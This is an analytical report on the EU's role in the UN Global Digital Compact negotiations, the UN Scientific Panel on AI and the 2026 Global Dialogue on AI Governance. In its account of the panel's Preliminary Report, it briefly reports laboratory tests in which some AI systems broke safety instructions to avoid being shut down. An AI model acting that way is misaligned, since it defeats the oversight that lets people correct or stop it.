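The table compares the EU's requests with the drafts they concern. For all topics except weapons, the draft is the second revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), to which the EU was responding on 1 July.

| Subject | What the EU asked for | Draft concerned | Adopted text | Result and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Stronger language, especially on the advisory service | "Takes note" of work on a service within existing resources | "Acknowledges" a service using existing and voluntary resources | Partly won: slightly better on the service, but vaguer on rights overall |
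| Multistakeholder governance | No centralised structures that sideline others | Yearly AI dialogue between states, with input from others | AI dialogue involving governments and all relevant stakeholders | Partly won: others can take part, but states set the terms |
| Data governance | No intergovernmental framework | Assembly to start talks on international "arrangements" | Working group under a UN science commission to hold a multistakeholder dialogue | Won: the Compact orders no negotiation between states |
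| AI fund | No new fund without a clear benefit | Secretary-General to establish a fund, no amount given | Secretary-General to propose financing options | Partly won: no fund yet, but the idea survived |
| Scientific panel | More detailed discussion | Panel with annual reports, terms to follow | Panel with no reporting schedule, terms to follow | Won, but only because the EU asked for so little |
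| Autonomous weapons | Human control over lethal force | Zero draft: standards for "non-military" AI safety | Whole Compact limited to the non-military domain | Lost: the subject fell outside the Compact |

The EU prevented an immediate negotiation on data rules through a change of procedure, but it did not settle whether one should ever take place. The United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) dropped the General Assembly's talks and instead asked the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, a UN body unrelated to the European Commission, to set up the working group. That body consists of states, and its working group may still recommend "fundamental principles" to the General Assembly.

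The second revision removed the fund's $100 million, and the third replaced the fund with an invitation to develop "innovative financing options". The fund was later named again, but with a weaker commitment. The UN's summary of the adopted *Global Digital Compact* describes that commitment as to "consider options for a Global Fund on AI", so governments that wanted a fund could raise it again.

The outcome on human rights is harder to judge, because some passages became stronger and others weaker. The third revision still required any restriction on internet access to meet tests of legality, necessity, proportionality and non-discrimination. DNSRF found that the fourth revision replaced those tests with a reference to national legislation compliant with international law. This was a loss for the EU, which had opposed internet shutdowns since its 2023 contribution, and the more favourable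 verb used for an advisory service does not make up for it.

The Compact was perhaps the wrong place to raise the issue of weapons, because the Pact for the Future deals with them separately and urges governments to press on with existing talks on autonomous weapons.

### How much the EU can take credit for

Some of the changes the EU liked came before its statement of 1 July, so the statement cannot have caused them. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) shows that the June draft had already turned the government contact group back into a dialogue, softened the data process and removed the fund's opening sum. The EU may have argued for these changes in May and June. The draft of 11 July moved the data and fund provisions closer still to the EU's position, and the statement could have influenced those later changes.

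Other delegations wanted many of the same things as the EU. The EU wanted the Compact to complement existing UN processes, and the Group of 77 wanted its follow-up to build on existing mechanisms and avoid duplication. Internet organisations had opposed new intergovernmental bodies since the first consultations. Digital Watch's *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024) records that the G77 and China, Iran, Nigeria and Switzerland, despite their different politics, all asked for a clear reference to the UN's earlier information society summits. Sweden's role as co-facilitator also proves little about EU influence, because Sweden shared the task with Zambia and had to find wording acceptable to everyone.

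The EU's strongest claim to have influenced the compact is on data governance. It said openly that it could not support an intergovernmental framework, and ten days later the co-facilitators removed the Assembly negotiation from the draft. In a process that aimed for consensus, a refusal backed by 27 UN members must have mattered. It is reasonable to say that the EU helped block the framework, but not that it did so alone.

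The EU had less success with requests that were recognisably its own. The zero draft named the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as a model for privacy law, alongside an African Union convention, but the first revision deleted both. The AI provisions cite UNESCO's Recommendation but not the OECD Principles, probably because UNESCO's membership is nearly universal and the OECD's is not. They do not mention the AI Act, although they call for "human-centric" technology and a "risk-based" approach to AI, both of which the EU had requested. "Human-centric" is close to language that dozens of governments had already accepted at the OECD. "Risk-based" is closer to the AI Act. The co-facilitators added it in May, three months after the EU asked for it, but included none of the Act's bans or legal duties.

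## Shaping the UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

In the Global Digital Compact, governments promised a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue on AI governance, but they still had to decide who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members and what the dialogue would produce. *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that in November 2024 the President of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica to lead the talks on these questions. The Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025.

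The EU took no side on the panel in its July 2024 statement on the Compact. By the time of the adoption, its firm priorities were a scientifically independent panel and a multistakeholder dialogue. Denmark's representative named both on the EU's behalf in a speech that the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* summarises.

### What the Assembly created

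Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates and sitting members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality.

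The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It must give governments one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and can add short briefs on particular themes. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, can update the Assembly up to twice a year. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue covers military AI.

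The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days, held alongside an existing UN event. In 2026 that was the AI for Good summit in Geneva, and in 2027 it will be a forum on science and technology in New York. The Dialogue's co-chairs write a summary, so governments do not have to agree on a text. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue will also consult governments on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, to inform the review of the Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

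### How the drafts changed

The EU joined the consensus although it was not entirely satisfied with the final text. The drafts show roughly what it wanted to change.

In the first revision, of 15 May 2025, a committee of 20 would have appointed the panel. The Secretary-General would have picked ten of the committee's members, and a new "Plenary on AI" would have elected the other ten from states' nominees. This Plenary, a subsidiary of the General Assembly, would also have given the panel input on its work, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). The co-facilitators removed the committee and the Plenary in June. The table follows the text from that point, starting with the second revision of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025).

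| Subject | Second revision, 4 June | Third revision, 24 June | Fourth revision, 17 July | Adopted, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations that get "due consideration" | States' and others' | States' and others' | No such clause | States' only |
| Disclosure of interests | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required |
| Cap of two members | None | Per nationality | Per affiliation | Per nationality or affiliation |
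| Political follow-up | A chapter in the Compact's review | A separate Assembly resolution | A declaration negotiated by governments | Consultations on common understandings |

Developing countries wanted a light-touch channel for governments to guide the panel on administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating experts, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke, who negotiated for these countries, recalls that Global North countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

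The EU's side won most of that argument. The Plenary was removed, and disclosure became compulsory. Its main loss came at the very end, in August, when the clause on states' nominations returned after being dropped from the UN General Assembly's fourth revision. The new clause was stronger than the version in the third revision, which had put other nominations beside those of states. This clause is probably one reason for the EU's dissatisfaction.

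The result on the Dialogue was more mixed. In June, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) called the second revision a clear regression, partly because it cut outside groups' role to a single plenary segment. The format hardly changed after that, but the political follow-up did. The plan for an Assembly resolution on AI governance proved contentious, and CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) regards the later switch from a negotiated declaration to consultations as the most significant change in the final text. The switch suited the EU in one way, because the EU had resisted negotiations between governments on data a year earlier. But companies and civil society groups could have endorsed the declaration, whereas the final text only requires the co-chairs to take their contributions into account.

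The resolution also contains no procedure for settling disagreements on the panel, no body to examine the disclosures and no duty to publish them. According to Oweke, this is because governments could not agree on more and settled for a vague text. A plenary of governments sets such rules at the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. That arrangement would have been hard to reconcile with the EU's wish to keep governments away from the AI panel, so the experts had to write their own rules.

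Holding out for better wording would have been risky. The G77 and China had said in June that they could not support the draft, and in August they stressed that they had been flexible. Denmark's representative valued the consensus itself as a signal that the UN was still relevant to fast-moving technology.

### Appointing the members over American objections

At the launch meeting in New York on 25 September 2025, Latvia's foreign minister spoke for the EU and its member states. She asked for a panel that covered social, legal, ethical and economic questions as well as technical ones (European Union, *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*, 2025). More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The 19 women and 21 men on the final list include philosophers, lawyers, economists and journalists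 as well as computer scientists, which gives the panel the breadth the EU requested.

The membership list in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) includes ten people from EU states among the panel's 40 members. Two of the ten are from Germany, and the United States and China also have two members each. The cap on nationality applies to each EU state separately. The ten members do not represent the EU or their governments, but Europeans have little reason to complain of neglect.

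The General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, after the United States insisted on a recorded vote. Paraguay also voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. No EU state voted against or abstained, and Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reported that America's allies in Europe voted in favour. However, 72 of the 193 UN members had no recorded vote, so some of the 27 EU governments may not have voted.

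According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. This was stronger opposition than in August, when the United States demanded a vote on a different resolution but let the one on the panel and the Dialogue pass. The criticism is weak when applied to the panel, which has no power to regulate and may not even recommend policies. It has more force against the Dialogue, because the consultations planned for 2027 could lead governments towards common positions, and some participants, including the EU, want those positions to be binding.

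Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing the expert's links to Russian institutions and management post at a state-owned bank. Cyprus's representative spoke for the EU, its member states and 15 other countries, including Ukraine. The representative did not discuss individual cases and called on all 40 experts to uphold the panel's independence.

### Requests for the first Dialogue

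On 8 April 2026, the EU mainly asked that the Dialogue not fragment AI governance further. It wanted the meeting to connect existing initiatives and make them compatible, and complained that the draft programme gave more than a day in total to plenary sessions. It also asked for a follow-up mechanism to track how countries carried out "agreed principles". Governments were not going to agree any principles in Geneva, so it is unclear what the mechanism would have tracked.

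The EU promised a written submission by the end of April, and repeated the promise at a meeting in Geneva, as the European Union's *Consultation on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* shows. On 14 May its delegation in New York went through the Dialogue's four themes in detail:

- On opportunities, it wanted the Dialogue to present responsible innovation as a benefit as well as a risk, and to take up the environment, languages and control over data.
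- On the divide between rich and poor countries, it asked for a map of what existing bodies already do, including the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, and for attention to AI agents, which act with little supervision.
- On safety, it proposed shared methods for auditing and certifying high-risk systems, because trust "cannot rest on self-assessment or voluntary disclosure alone".
- On human rights, it objected to putting binding rights on the same footing as transparency and human oversight, which it regards as means of enforcing them.

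The last objection is hard to reconcile with the EU's April statement, which proposed a title for the same theme that combined human rights, accountability and transparency. The passage on data also differs in tone from the EU's position in 2024, when it opposed an intergovernmental framework. The EU now called for frameworks on data-sharing and "data sovereignty", particularly for developing countries, but did not propose that governments negotiate one.

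To keep work going between the Dialogues, the EU suggested informal groups open to anyone interested, regular consultations on the main themes, and a co-chairs' summary that would record disagreements as well as common ground.

The EU's proposals on safety raise an old difficulty, because the EU has its own law to promote. It asked for "a baseline of shared binding principles and guardrails" that would build on existing binding frameworks. It gave the example of international human rights law, which is already universal, and said it would welcome the experience of the African Union and of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. This falls short of asking others to copy the AI Act, but the proposals on "high-risk" systems, audits and certification are close to the Act's approach, and companies that already comply with the Act could probably meet a global version at little cost. A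 government with no AI law of its own could reasonably suspect that a universal baseline would resemble the EU's law.

### Questions for the panel

In March, the panel's members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. They briefed the Assembly on 19 June, and the EU had many questions for them, three of which were about the gaps in the resolution.

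The EU first asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest in practice. It wanted safeguards to keep members' employers out of the panel's internal deliberations. The worry is reasonable, since Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. The EU also asked how the panel dealt with genuine scientific disagreements and whether its report would show them. Finally, it asked how a body that reports once a year could keep up with AI.

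To address speed, the European Union proposed short briefs on nine subjects: recent developments in AI, the environment, human rights due diligence, education, the labour market, children, cybersecurity, malicious use by non-state actors, and AI's contribution to development and well-being.

The panel was already doing some of this. In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Bengio describes seven working groups, whose meetings and drafts were open to every member, and promises briefs before the first full report in 2027. Ressa told delegates that forty scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and that delegates should read the report as the minimum of the panel's concern. The panel had largely finished its text by the time of the briefing, so the EU's questions came too late to shape it.

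### The first findings against the EU's requests

The panel released its Preliminary Report on 1 July, less than five months after the appointments. The report's central warning is that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. It also finds that nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous systems, and that in laboratory tests some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. On the concentration of power, it cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%.

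Its description of AI closely follows the OECD's definition, with "actions" added to the list of outputs.

The EU's request for an independent panel has been only partly met. Members must disclose their interests, and the UN has no right to review or approve the findings. But Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's report contains no declarations of individual members' interests. It names the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. Two of the three donor governments belong to the EU, which has demanded that the panel be free of "any external pressure or influence". Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. They are not complete outsiders, since Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

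The report does less to meet the request on disagreement. It presents a "broad consensus" and adds that no member need endorse every point, so readers learn that members disagreed but not about what. Tucker and colleagues consider this a failure to fulfil the panel's mandate to document disagreements as well as consensus. Ressa's remark about the floor suggests that some members would have gone further on the risks, and a government deciding whether to take a costly precaution would want to know how many and why.

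The panel was fast, but speed conflicts with rigour. An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, largely because of its reviews, and Oweke notes that the new panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The EU wants both quick briefs and "rigorous, peer-reviewed" evidence, and it may not be able to have both. Most of the EU's nine subjects fall within the fields of the panel's seven working groups, but the panel had set up those groups before the EU made its list. The EU had also asked for equal attention to industrial AI and to models not based on language, but the panel made general-purpose systems its main topic.

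The report also gave the AI Act little support. It describes existing governance instruments as fragmented and finds that they rarely measure real-world effects. Tucker and colleagues argue that the panel should have built on laws already in operation, such as the Act and China's rules on algorithms. But the EU had wanted an independent panel, and such a panel was free not to endorse EU law. Much of the Act is also too new to have produced evidence of its effects.

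The UN panel's work overlaps with a second assessment, led by Bengio, particularly on frontier AI, which raises the question of whether the world needed another one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) had reviewed the evidence on general-purpose AI only five months earlier, with more than 100 experts and an advisory panel that included nominees of the EU, the UN and the OECD. The UN panel adds most on subjects such as agriculture, languages and the gap between rich and poor countries, and through members whom the whole Assembly appointed. In the summer of 2025 the Commission had also called for 60 experts to help enforce the AI Act by advising regulators on particular models and risks, which is a different job (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission opened consultation on selection of experts for Scientific Panel*, 2025). Supporting all three is still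 a little awkward for the EU, which warned against fragmentation in April.

### Geneva, July 2026

Roberto Viola, the head of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for AI, spoke for the EU and its member states at the Dialogue on 6–7 July. A minister, national diplomats and the EU delegation had delivered the earlier statements in New York.

Much of what Viola said repeated the two priorities. He called the panel's full independence "critical" and multistakeholder participation essential. But according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), he also promoted Europe's supercomputers, its "AI-first approach" and a "sovereign AI ecosystem". The International Digital Strategy, which the Commission and the High Representative published in June 2025 during the talks on the resolution, similarly combines support for European technology businesses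 abroad with work on global digital rules. Viola offered to share the EU's experience and to learn from that of other countries, but he did not ask them to adopt the AI Act.

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants at the meeting, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations, while the European Union's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) puts attendance at over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries. By either count, many participants came from outside government, but they had less plenary time than governments did. In the timetable published by eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first day opened with over five hours of plenary sessions, two of them for governments and one for a multistakeholder segment. Thematic sessions began only after that, so the EU's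 complaint about plenary time had little visible effect.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas of emerging convergence that the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador, found. First, AI holds promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks. Second, divides in computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them requires investment. Third, human rights, above all the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life. Fourth, no government or company can govern AI alone, so existing initiatives should become more coherent and interoperable.

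The EU had asked for the last two, and child safety had featured in its statements since April. It can claim little credit for these aims because so many governments share them. The four areas omit its more demanding requests: a binding baseline, common audit methods and a mechanism to track what countries do.

Those requests can be raised again in May 2027, when the second Dialogue meets in New York and its co-chairs consult governments on common understandings. The EU will then have to decide how hard to press. A binding baseline would need the agreement of states, including the G77's members and perhaps a hostile United States, and only governments would decide the final wording. The EU has spent three years trying to keep this kind of negotiation from crowding out participants other than governments.
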